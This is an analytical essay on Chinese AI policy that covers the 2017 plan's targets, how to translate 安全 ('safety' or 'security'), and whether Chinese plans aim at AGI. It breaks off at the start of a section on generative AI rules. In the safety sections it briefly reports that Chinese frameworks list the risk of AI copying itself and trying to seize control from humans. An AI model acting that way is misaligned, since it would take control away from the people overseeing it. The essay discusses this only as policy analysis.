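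There is a similar gap in data centre investment. American companies invested about ten times as much as Chinese companies in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group, cited by the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT (2026). For 2026, the 2 trillion yuan projection implies about $60 billion a year from all investors, according to Trivium's calculation, compared with $760 billion of capital spending by the largest American cloud companies.

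### How a plan without a budget moves money

In DigiChina's translation, the plan's headline goals take up about 530 words, while the list of tasks runs to 6,704 and includes maritime robots, parcel sorting and smart fisheries. Matt Sheehan argued in February 2018, in the MacroPolo article that described the plan as a "wish list", that the long list mattered more. A mayor can do little to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, but can pay for a robot demonstration, and the State Council's endorsement of AI gave officials a new way to stand out when the Party decided on promotions.

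In this account, officials have three main tools: subsidies, public purchasing and demonstration projects. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved there. A branch of Beijing's police spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people on security cameras. Sheehan contrasted this approach with high-speed rail, which central officials designed and state-owned companies mostly built. He made exceptions for AI chips and military projects, where Beijing gave more direct orders. He also expected tens of billions of dollars of waste and corruption.

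The Party doesn't publish its criteria for promotion, so the motive is partly inferred. Local governments' actions are better documented. Triolo and Goodrich listed local AI policies from late 2017, including a Wuhan development zone's fund of 200 million yuan a year. They also found that a planned AI park in Beijing had no major resources behind it, and noted that earlier national pushes on big data and the internet of things seemed to have faded.

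In a 2018 report, Ding examined how much of this activity the plan had started. Much of it predated the plan. China's planning agency and three other bodies had issued a three-year AI plan in 2016, aiming at a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. In February 2017 the government added AI to its list of "megaprojects", which bring substantial research funding. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council's plan appeared. Ding concluded that the plan "formalizes" existing efforts and signals that AI had become a national priority. In a later essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Ding emphasized provincial and local governments more, an argument close to Sheehan's.

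### The case that central plans work

Leia Wang gives the central government more credit. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, a 2026 article based partly on interviews with Chinese investors, Wang argues that state money follows Beijing's signals and private money follows state money. The clearest example is humanoid robots. In November 2023 the industry ministry named them a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities then wrote their own robot plans and set up funds, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. In the first nine months of 2025, startups building robots and other physical AI systems raised about 50 billion yuan.

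The central government has also invested directly, including through a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies in January 2025. Guidance funds of all kinds have 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments, though Wang points out that this figure counts promised capital, not paid-in capital. State investors supplied 82 per cent of new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024. That share overstates how much the state has increased its investment, because it partly reflects the retreat of foreign and private investors.

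Ding conceded part of this in a 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, saying that the Chinese government is good at hitting research spending targets because it can order the spending, but is much less successful at widespread technical education.

### The record against the targets

According to official figures, China easily beat its 2025 target of 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, put the industry's size at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target and already more than the target for 2030. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026), citing the national statistics bureau, gives 2026 as the year the industry passes 1.2 trillion, after growth of nearly 30 per cent, which implies about 920 billion for 2025. The two figures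 for 2025 conflict, but both are far above the target.

The definition of "core" matters more than this disagreement. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reported that a research institute under Li's ministry also arrived at 1.2 trillion yuan, but for the whole "AI industry", with applications making up 55 per cent. Ding's reading of "core" excludes applications built for particular industries. Subtracting the full 55 per cent leaves about 540 billion yuan, which still exceeds the 2025 target but is only about half of the 2030 one.

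China probably met the 2020 target on the broad definition. If the industry had been smaller than 150 billion yuan in 2020, it would have had to grow by more than 50 per cent a year to reach 1.2 trillion in 2025, and the institute reports growth of 40 per cent for the latest year. On the narrow definition, the required growth is only 29 per cent a year, so China could have missed the 2020 target and still reached the 2025 figure. In 2026, the head of the planning agency still gave 10 trillion yuan by 2030 as the goal for related industries, according to Dear Hueman, a website relaying a China Daily report. Officials have not raised that goal since 2017, even though, by their count, the core industry reached its 2030 target five years early.

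None of this shows that the plan caused the growth. Wang traces China's rush into language models, at least 130 of them by mid-2023, to the launch of ChatGPT, an American product. The robot boom, however, followed a ministry document. The evidence fits Ding and Sheehan's account of where the effort came from, and Wang's account of Beijing's ability to steer it towards a particular product.

Gross output can also overstate the plan's success, because chips sold to a data centre count as the supplier's sales even if the data centre sits idle. Wang reports that many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity since 2023. MERICS, a German research institute on China, suggests that productivity per worker in each industry would be a better test of AI Plus. Local governments that are short of money are now rushing to join the programme.

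## One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

The 2017 AI plan also has a section on supervising AI, and its meaning in English depends heavily on how translators handle the word anquan (安全). Anquan covers both protection from accidents (safety) and protection from enemies (security). A neighbouring word usually shows which the writer means, as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security). 人工智能安全 ("AI anquan") is much less clear. It could mean stopping AI from failing, protecting AI systems from hackers, or protecting the state from people who use AI against it.

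Translators therefore choose by context. CSET titled its translation of a TC260 draft *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, had used "security" in its own English title. CSET explains in a note that it preferred "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, whereas "security" suggests deliberate abuse or sabotage. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which is meant.

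"AI safety" also has a narrower meaning in English, where it usually refers to the worry that very powerful AI could be catastrophic for humanity. A reader who sees the phrase in a Chinese policy may think of that worry even if the officials who wrote it had faulty self-driving cars in mind.

### Wei Dai's correction

In August 2017 a user of LessWrong, an online forum long interested in AI catastrophe, posted a link to the commentaries by Creemers and colleagues. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, replied that DigiChina's translation of the plan contained errors. He thought the main one was that the translators had written "security" throughout the section on supervision without working out whether "safety" or "security" fitted. He retranslated the section himself.

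| Chinese | DigiChina | Wei Dai |
|---|---|---|
| 安全监管和评估体系 | "security supervision and evaluation system" | "safety supervision and evaluation system" |
| 安全可控 | "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" |
| 安全认证 | "security certification" | "safety certification" |

A reader of DigiChina's version would think the government was guarding against hackers and hostile states and had little interest in AI that goes wrong by itself. In Wei Dai's version, the government plans to test AI products for faults and watch for accidents.

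The rest of the section mostly supports Wei Dai. China's State Council asks for tests of AI systems' complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (how far people can understand why a system does what it does). It tells officials to concentrate on jobs in the short term and on social ethics in the long term. These concerns have little to do with enemies. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs also chose "safety supervision" and "AI safety certification" in its translation. Wei Dai chose his wording by context. He kept "national security" and "cybersecurity", and wrote "safety and security protection system" where he apparently thought the word meant both.

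His case is weakest for 安全可控. Chinese leaders had for years called in speeches for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Given that history, "secure and controllable" is a defensible translation.

DigiChina's translators clearly knew that 安全 could mean "safety". They wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable" in the plan's first part, and they translated 安全监管 as "safety supervision" shortly before translating the same four characters as "security supervision". The inconsistency may be because four people worked on the text. Since 安全 can also mean "security", that word is a poor choice here rather than a mistranslation, but it understates China's interest in faulty AI.

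Wei Dai's correction could mislead people in the other direction. On LessWrong, "AI safety" suggests preventing an AI from escaping human control, and the supervision section doesn't mention that.

### "Robot alienation"

Another part of the plan might mention it. The State Council wants China to help study 机器人异化, which it lists with safety supervision among the major problems all countries share. Both English translations render the term as "robot alienation", and David Krueger, an AI researcher, asked on LessWrong what that meant.

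Wei Dai explained that the first character of 异化 literally means "different" or "abnormal" and the second means "transform". In China the word usually refers to Karl Marx's theory of alienation, in which workers become estranged from their work and from what they produce. He searched for the whole phrase and found few uses of it outside the plan. He guessed that it meant robots developing alien values that don't match people's. Krueger passed on a friend's guess that it meant the alienation of people who lose their jobs to robots.

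Chinese philosophers do apply Marx's term to AI. Sun (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, warns of an existing or imminent risk of alienation, but the title shows that this means the alienation of humans. In the plan, the word before 异化 is "robot". The word in that position normally names the thing that changes, as in 劳动异化, the alienation of labour. The plan also deals with lost jobs separately, under training. Both points favour Wei Dai's guess, but it is still a guess about one phrase that the State Council never explained, and it isn't enough to show that China's government was worried about rogue AI in 2017.

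### The Third Plenum decision

The characters 安全监管 appeared again seven years later in a much more authoritative text, the decision of the Party Central Committee's Third Plenum in July 2024. The Third Plenum is a meeting that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years. The decision included the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which the Party's official English version translates as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

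安全 appears three times in quick succession here. The Party's translators translated 生物安全 as "biosafety and biosecurity", 网络安全 as "cybersecurity", and 安全 in the AI clause as "safety".

Sheehan argues that they were right about AI because the clause appears in a subsection on public security, alside disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological threats. The decision covers generative AI separately, under cyberspace and public opinion, according to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a ChinaTalk post that sets the Chinese text beside the official English. Sheehan concludes that the safety clause is about large-scale threats to the public, and says "with confidence" that it is not about chatbot output.

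The firm Hutong Research read the same decision differently, writing in *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024) that Beijing still saw AI governance through a "content-centric lens". That fairly describes China's binding AI rules at the time, but Sheehan has the better argument about this clause, because the drafters addressed content in a different section.

Even if the clause isn't about content, it may not be about catastrophe either. Sheehan reports that an official explainer published with the decision named AI's risks to jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", all of which the State Council had already named in 2017. An article in *People's Daily* came closer to the Western idea of AI safety by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan calls the picture mixed, which seems right. The newsletter *AI Safety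 in China* also found the plenum's wording vaguer than that of the April 2025 Politburo readout, which mentions monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

In September 2024, TC260 gave a much fuller account of what it meant by 安全 when it published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a non-binding document with an official English text. Its English title uses "safety", but one of its headings is "Safety and security risks", and a passage on "information and content safety" warns of threats to "ideological security". The state newspaper China Daily instead used "security" for the title in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), as did the law firm Bird & Bird for the next version in *China TMT* (2025).

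The list of risks includes both accidents and deliberate harm. AI might invent facts or leak personal data. Hostile actors might use it for "cognitive warfare", and foreign governments might cut off China's supply of chips. The last risk is that AI could copy itself, become self-aware and attempt to "seize control from humans". This is an explicit version of the fear that Wei Dai thought he saw in "robot alienation".

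Version 2.0, which TC260 released on 15 September 2025 under the same English title, covers this fear in more detail. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) point to an appendix of principles that begins with human control, and to proposals for "circuit breakers" that could stop an AI system in an extreme situation. The update also covers job losses and the risks of openly released models.

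"Loss of control" (失控) is also ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. It quotes two uses from version 2.0. In one, an AI competes with humanity for control. In the other, knowledge of how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons gets out of control because terrorists use AI to learn it. Counting every mention of "loss of control" as evidence of Chinese concern about rogue AI will therefore overstate that concern.

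### Catastrophe or political control

Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about catastrophic risk in these texts. Sheehan traces it to 2021, when an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi repeated the idea in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. This is strong evidence because the phrase doesn't contain 安全, so its meaning doesn't depend on whether a translator chooses "safety" or "security".

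Rogier Creemers, one of the 2017 plan's translators, reviewed several earlier Chinese texts and instead put risk management first among China's priorities, particularly the management of undesirable content and other threats to "regime integrity" (Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS also named online information as a top concern.

Alex Colville went further in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (July 2025). He was answering Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Part of the dispute was over a pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Its Chinese title has only 安全, while its English version has "AI safety and security". Singer had taken the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed about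 safeguards against catastrophe.

Colville pointed out that ten of the signatories had also contributed to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard's list of "safety" risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". He concluded that the companies probably understood the pledge in the same way, as a Party-led project that put political security first.

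That inference is reasonable but incomplete, since a company can worry about censors and runaway AI at once. The two sides are closer on priorities than they sound, because Sheehan and Singer accept that control of political content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect this to change. They disagree with Colville about whether catastrophic risk is also a serious concern. Their best argument is that TC260 presented version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China promoted a different AI initiative, and that the first version had led to new Chinese technical standards. Officials who only wanted to reassure foreigners would probably have done neither.

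Version 2.0, published after Colville's article, makes his scepticism about catastrophic risk harder to maintain but does not affect his point about priorities. Either way, Clark's sentence is too strong. China's government worries about *some* of the same risks, but also about others, such as threats to its ideology, that Clark would presumably not call safety risks.

### When the authors mean both

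When the passage identifies the danger, one translation is correct. It is "safety" for a certificate showing that an AI product has passed tests for faults, and "security" for the plan's line about AI and state secrets.

In the framework's title, by contrast, 安全 means both safety and security. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 for the CAC's website. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Wang described the framework's aims as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A Wang Yingchun, probably the same person, is also listed among the drafters of the standard that Colville criticised, which would mean that one researcher has worked on both kinds of 安全. The Party has its own reason to group them together, since, as Sheehan and Singer note, an AI that escapes human control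 also escapes the Party's control.

For such a title, "safety and security" is clumsy but accurate. "Safety" alone hides the ideology, and "security" alone hides the runaway AI.

An official English title is only weak evidence of what the authors meant. TC260 used "security" for its chatbot standard, which is mostly for Chinese companies, and "safety" for the two frameworks. The CAC published version 2.0 in both languages, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 may have chosen "safety" because foreigners would welcome it, but the documents may also have had different drafters. The name of the body that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is a clearer case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives its English name as the China AI Safety and Development Association, while the Chinese name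 puts development first.

The ambiguity now matters for diplomacy too. AI safety was back on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Two months later, Sheehan (2026) argued for "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. American and Chinese officials could easily agree to discuss 安全 and arrive with different lists of dangers. They would depend less on translation if they named the danger they meant, such as an AI that resists being shut down or one that helps someone build a biological weapon.

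## Whether Chinese plans aim at artificial general intelligence

The term 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng) has two English translations, and the choice between them can determine whether a Chinese plan sounds like a bid for the most powerful technology ever built or like industrial policy. Some translators use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Others prefer "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, as any modern chatbot can.

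### Where the term came from

The term 通用人工智能 began as a name for AGI, according to the history William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET gave in an interview with Kuo for The Diplomat. Ben Goertzel, an AGI advocate who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in English in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misconstrue "GAI".

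AGI is a legitimate translation of 通用人工智能, but later writers who use the term may not all mean AGI, because it is also a plain description that anyone could put together. 人工智能 is "artificial intelligence", and 通用 is an everyday adjective meaning "universal" or "for general use". Its opposite is 专用, "for a special use". An official who has never heard of Pei Wang can write 通用人工智能 and mean only AI that does more than one job.

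Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, mostly uses a neutral translation, "general artificial intelligence", which keeps the Chinese term's ambiguity, and notes that the right English depends on context. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a study that collected Chinese government documents by keyword, glosses the term as roughly "artificial general intelligence". This gloss is harmless in a keyword search, but a reader who took it literally would count every document about general-purpose AI as one about AGI.

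### Three official sentences

Much of the argument is about three sentences from central documents. The table leaves the disputed term in Chinese.

| Text | Wording | Setting | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | "data-driven 通用人工智能 mathematical models and theories" | A list of research topics | General-purpose AI, weakly |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | "attach importance to the development of 通用人工智能" | A meeting on the economy | General-purpose AI, with hints of more |
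| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "explore development paths for 通用人工智能" | A sentence on new AI techniques | AGI, as a research aim |

The State Council put the 2017 line in a box on basic theory, as the last of several topics under "big data intelligence". DigiChina translates it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The second "data" is a mistranslation of 数学, which means "mathematics"; the word for "data", 数据, appears a few characters earlier. Readers would not connect "common AI" with AGI, so anyone searching DigiChina's English for the disputed term would miss this line.

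In a third possible reading, 通用 describes the mathematical models instead of the AI. The State Council would then have wanted general mathematical models of AI and wouldn't have been using Wang's term. The emphasis on big data suggests one of the modest readings, though a researcher applying for funding under this heading could reasonably have thought of AGI.

The same part of the 2017 AI plan contains better evidence of high ambitions. The State Council asks for research into "blended" human-machine intelligence, with the aim, in DigiChina's translation, of building systems in which learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This plainly refers to human-level ability, although the plan describes this kind of research as keeping a human "in the loop".

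A CSET study states that China's intent to create AGI "was announced" in the 2017 AI plan. This is too strong under any translation, because the State Council named 通用人工智能 as a research topic but left it out of the goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. In 2026 a LessWrong commenter cited an essay whose title denies that building AGI was a goal of the plan. The denial is correct even if the Chinese term does mean AGI there. According to the commenter, the essay argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation, which is a separate and less certain claim.

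In April 2023 the Politburo promoted 通用人工智能 for the first time. It did so at a meeting about the economy, in a sentence straight after one on electric vehicles, charging stations and the power grid. *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, a ChinaTalk newsletter by Irene and Westgarth, translates the term as "general artificial intelligence" but uses "AGI" in its headline and commentary. It also cites earlier official uses. In 2019 a prosecutors' newspaper ran an opinion piece on criminal responsibility for "AGI robots", which suggests machines that act like people. In 2021 Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park", a name that could cover many kinds of work.

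A couple of months after the meeting, the state newspaper *People's Daily* explained the new phrase in an article that divided AI into specialised and general kinds. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) uses the article as evidence that the Politburo meant "general AI" and not AGI as Americans understand it. The Skeptic makes the same argument in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic".

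The article supports them less than they suggest. In the passage Chan quotes, general AI is "also known as strong AI" (强人工智能), a name for human-like AI. It can reason from one case to another as a person does and solve new problems creatively. Heide found a similar definition in *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, which listed universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. The contrast with specialised AI is weak evidence, because English speakers also explain AGI by contrasting it with "narrow" AI.

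The meeting took place five months after the release of ChatGPT, so the Politburo was probably thinking of large language models. But the newspapers seem to have treated such models as an early form of something much more human-like. "General AI" is therefore safer than either of the usual translations. (Chan also refers at one point to a 2023 "study session on AI". The slip makes the choice of words look more considered than it probably was, since leaders at a session devoted to AI would have had far more reason to weigh the term.)

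The strongest evidence for the AGI reading is in the Five-Year Plan. The plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied AI such as robots, and swarms of cooperating machines. It then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". General-purpose AI was already widely used in China by March 2026, so it would be odd to tell officials to look for paths to it. The phrase isn't conclusive, because 发展路径 ("development paths") can also mean ways of developing an industry that already exists.

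It is not much of a commitment either. It takes up half a sentence, with no target or budget, in a plan that mentions AI more than fifty times, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay in American Affairs. A LessWrong post about the sentence was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, which is much firmer than the plan's word, "explore". A commenter replied with the essay on the 2017 AI plan, and another participant answered that this "certainly changes things". It shouldn't have changed much, because the best translation of a research topic from 2017 may not be the best one for a sentence written nine years later. A later comment made the better point that a Five-Year Plan can direct officials' careers and state resources in a way the 2017 document couldn't.

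### The case that China wants AGI

Hannas and Chang think people should stop arguing about the translation. They say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They conclude that the two countries are talking about "the same endgame".

That evidence deserves weight because few of those who disagree can have read as much of the material. It is most convincing about scientists. CSET's study of papers published between 2018 and 2022 found that most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. But a count of documents can't show what officials mean unless it separates research papers from policy documents. The meaning is fairly clear where a writer adds "AGI" in brackets, but none of the three sentences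 in the table includes it.

Matthew Johnson made a more detailed case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank. He argues that the Party has moved AGI "from implicit objective to explicit policy goal", and that it sees frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one strategy.

Johnson contradicts himself about when the term 通用人工智能 entered policy. Early in the article he quotes a line on mathematical models from the 2017 AI plan that includes the term. Later he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" it by name. The State Council's text shows that the earlier statement is correct. The mistake matters because Johnson's account depends on when the term arrived. If it was in national policy from the beginning, its appearance in later documents can't by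 itself show that AGI had become an explicit goal.

Johnson also sees AGI where the term does not appear. At a June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate 通用大模型 (general large models) and 行业专用大模型 (large models for particular industries). The contrast between the two shows that 通用 here means "general-purpose", and reading it as AGI is a mistranslation. Johnson nevertheless concludes from the meeting that AGI had become part of the "operating system" of industrial strategy. Johnson also says that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark in AI Plus, which never mentions AGI.

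His local evidence is much better. In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with backing from the city government and the national science and education ministries. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, had been a leading computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people, which clearly means more than ordinary chatbots. Zhu's idea of AGI differs, though, from the one common in Silicon Valley. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he presents Tong Tong, a virtual child that started by recognising toys and now does household chores, as the first real AGI agent. He dismisses most company executives who talk about AGI as entrepreneurs using the word to raise money.

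Beijing's city measures of May 2023 are harder to classify. They cover shared computing power, open training data and research on large models, along with uses in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. They also call for "exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能 through embodied and brain-inspired systems, wording very close to that of the Five-Year Plan three years later. Heide notes that the city also supported research on aligning AI with human intentions, and saw local and national policy moving towards the methods of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chan finds that the same measures hardly differ from any other AI policy. Both descriptions are accurate. OpenAI is pursuing AGI through large models, so a city that subsidises such models is helping companies follow the same approach, whether or not its officials believe in the goal.

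Other local programmes look more like ordinary industrial policy. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and helped host a competition with more than 300 teams in December 2023. It offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province. Inner Mongolia held a contest for more than 120 companies the same month. Shanghai's programme of April 2025 was more scientific, and divided the field into embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence.

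Johnson's broader idea, that adoption and AGI research can serve the same end, survives these objections. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* argues that exposing AI to real-world problems supports China's progress towards general AI. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), describes a similar method in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. A model acts in the world through "hands and feet", observes the results, learns from them and acts again. If this works, factory robots could advance AGI as well as make cars. But the theory then becomes almost impossible to test, because nearly any AI policy would count as evidence for it.

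### The case that China wants adoption

AI Plus is the best evidence that Chinese plans do not aim at AGI. The State Council's headline targets are for adoption of products such as AI agents and smart devices, at 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Trivium China called the absence of AGI, superintelligence or any similar idea a "glaring omission". The State Council also asks for research into basic theory and more efficient ways to train models, but it sets no target for how capable the models should become.

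Central policy has continued in this direction since the Five-Year Plan. In October 2026 the industry ministry published an "AI Plus Software" plan with goals for 2028, including AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software companies and 100 flagship applications for AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026) reports that, the day before, the State Council had called for application-driven innovation.

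Chan offers three explanations for why Chinese officials seem less interested in AGI than American ones. They are less sure that present methods will lead to AGI soon. They don't assume that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything, and Chinese researchers often expect to catch up quickly once someone else has proved that a method works. They also tend to treat AI like electricity or the internet, as a technology that will improve many industries over a long period. Chan writes that nobody "won" the internet, and points out that AI Plus resembles "Internet Plus", a Chinese policy of 2015.

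The evidence for the second explanation comes mainly from company scientists. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told a conference that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once others have shown that it works, and gave electric cars as an example. Officials may well think the same, but his remark isn't a statement of government policy.

Chan's stronger evidence is what the government has done. A government rushing to build AGI would probably have let companies import as many of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips as they could get, but when Chan wrote in February 2026, Beijing was limiting imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. It had not taken over the data centres of Alibaba and Tencent to pool their computing power, and it was encouraging companies to release their models openly, which lets rivals benefit from any advance. This is good evidence against a crash programme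 but weaker evidence against a slow one, because a government that expected AGI in twenty years might also want its own chip industry first.

The industry ministry's funding suggests the same conclusion. In the ChinaTalk debate, the Skeptic describes projects that the ministry funded under the heading of AGI, which aimed for data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000. The ministry had put AGI in the same funding round as the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

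The Believer's best reply on funding is a five-year, 1 trillion yuan programme that the Bank of China announced in January 2025. The Skeptic answers that the programme covers the whole AI industry, including robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case about the government, but warned that the evidence only reflected the situation in early 2025.

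The Believer also mentions Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 Gao wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and was the commanding height of competition between great powers. The Skeptic never really answers this. Gao's article shows that talk of human-like AI had reached people with access to Xi, though one scientist's article isn't a government decision.

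### Companies, the army and the central government

Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence capable of improving itself would follow. Some dissent, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the best AI was still far from AGI.

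Some accounts understate this ambition. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* (2025), Qian wrote that Z.ai was the only Chinese AI startup besides DeepSeek to openly claim an interest in AGI. Yang's remark alone shows that this was wrong. Qian is more persuasive about how loosely people in China use the English letters "AGI". Shanghai has an AGI Bar that advertises itself as "all about bubbles". The Chinese wiki "Way to AGI" has had more than two million visitors, but Qian found that only two of its hundreds of documents were about AGI as a concept. Most of the rest teach people how to use AI tools and make money from them.

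The founders' ambitions don't show what the government intends. Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, and the meetings showed that the leadership approved of DeepSeek. Liang and Li reportedly discussed the government's annual work report. The report then promoted AI Plus and the wide use of large models, as the Skeptic notes, and did not address AGI. The founders' ambitions also don't show that their companies can achieve them. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

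The army's views are less visible, which makes one essay in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), unusually interesting. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) discusses how AGI might change war. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

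Rong and Hu reject the view that AI merely improves existing weapons. They argue that AGI would be far more disruptive, mainly because it would speed up scientific progress. They fear that it would give an advantage to whoever attacks first, and they ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves. They end by urging readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and to prepare for an adversary to use it in a surprise attack.

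Rong and Hu's wording leaves less doubt than usual about what they mean by AGI. They write 通用人工智能 once and then use the English letters "AGI" throughout. The English translator, who published the essay on LessWrong in 2026, takes this as a sign that they mean transformative AI and not the general-purpose kind. The acronym helps, since no one would expand it as "general-purpose AI", but the letters alone prove little, as the AGI Bar shows. The newspaper editor's introductory note is better evidence because it defines AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Even in this essay the meaning shifts, since Rong and Hu later call large language models "a representative form of AGI".

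An essay in a newspaper can't show that the PLA has a programme to build AGI. This one appeared on page 7, in a forum for military debate, and most of its headings are questions, such as whether AGI will make war disappear. Editors check that the newspaper's contents agree with the positions of the Party and the army, so publication shows that the subject was acceptable and that a prominent strategist took it seriously. The translator found no visible follow-up, and in 2025 and 2026 PLA writers turned to more practical subjects, such as procurement and how to use DeepSeek's models. The translator concludes only that it is wrong to assume that no one at the top in China is thinking strategically about AGI. This usefully corrects outside accounts based on civilian documents. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a critic of the AI race story, has acknowledged that he had no insight into China's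 defence sector.

The central government may not have a single aim. American Affairs argues that the government hasn't yet chosen one approach to AI and is supporting several, including large language models, embodied AI and the spread of applications. This fits the documents better than Johnson's claim that AGI is central, or the stronger of two claims by Chan. In February 2026, Chan wrote that Chinese policymakers "don't seem focused" on a race to AGI, which the evidence supports. That April, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in written testimony that their goal "is not to achieve AGI". By then the National People's Congress had approved a plan to "explore development paths" for what may well be AGI, so the second claim needed qualification.

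Trivium China suggested in August 2025 that Beijing might well issue a policy on AGI if the rest of the world kept talking about it. Its precedent was the metaverse, which Chinese officials adopted as a policy term within a year of Mark Zuckerberg promoting it, though their policies were mostly about industrial uses of virtual reality. The Five-Year Plan's half-sentence on general AI could likewise lead mostly to policies on industrial uses. It would mean much more if a ministry gave it a deadline, a budget or a very large supply of chips.

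## China's generative AI rules and how they were reported

China's AI plans set goals for officials, while its generative AI rules set requirements that companies must meet before offering a chatbot to the public. Some Western readers wrongly described the rules as strict enough to cripple Chinese AI, and others wrongly treated China as barely regulating AI. Part of the confusion comes from a draft of the rules that was out of date within three months.

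### What changed between April and July 2023

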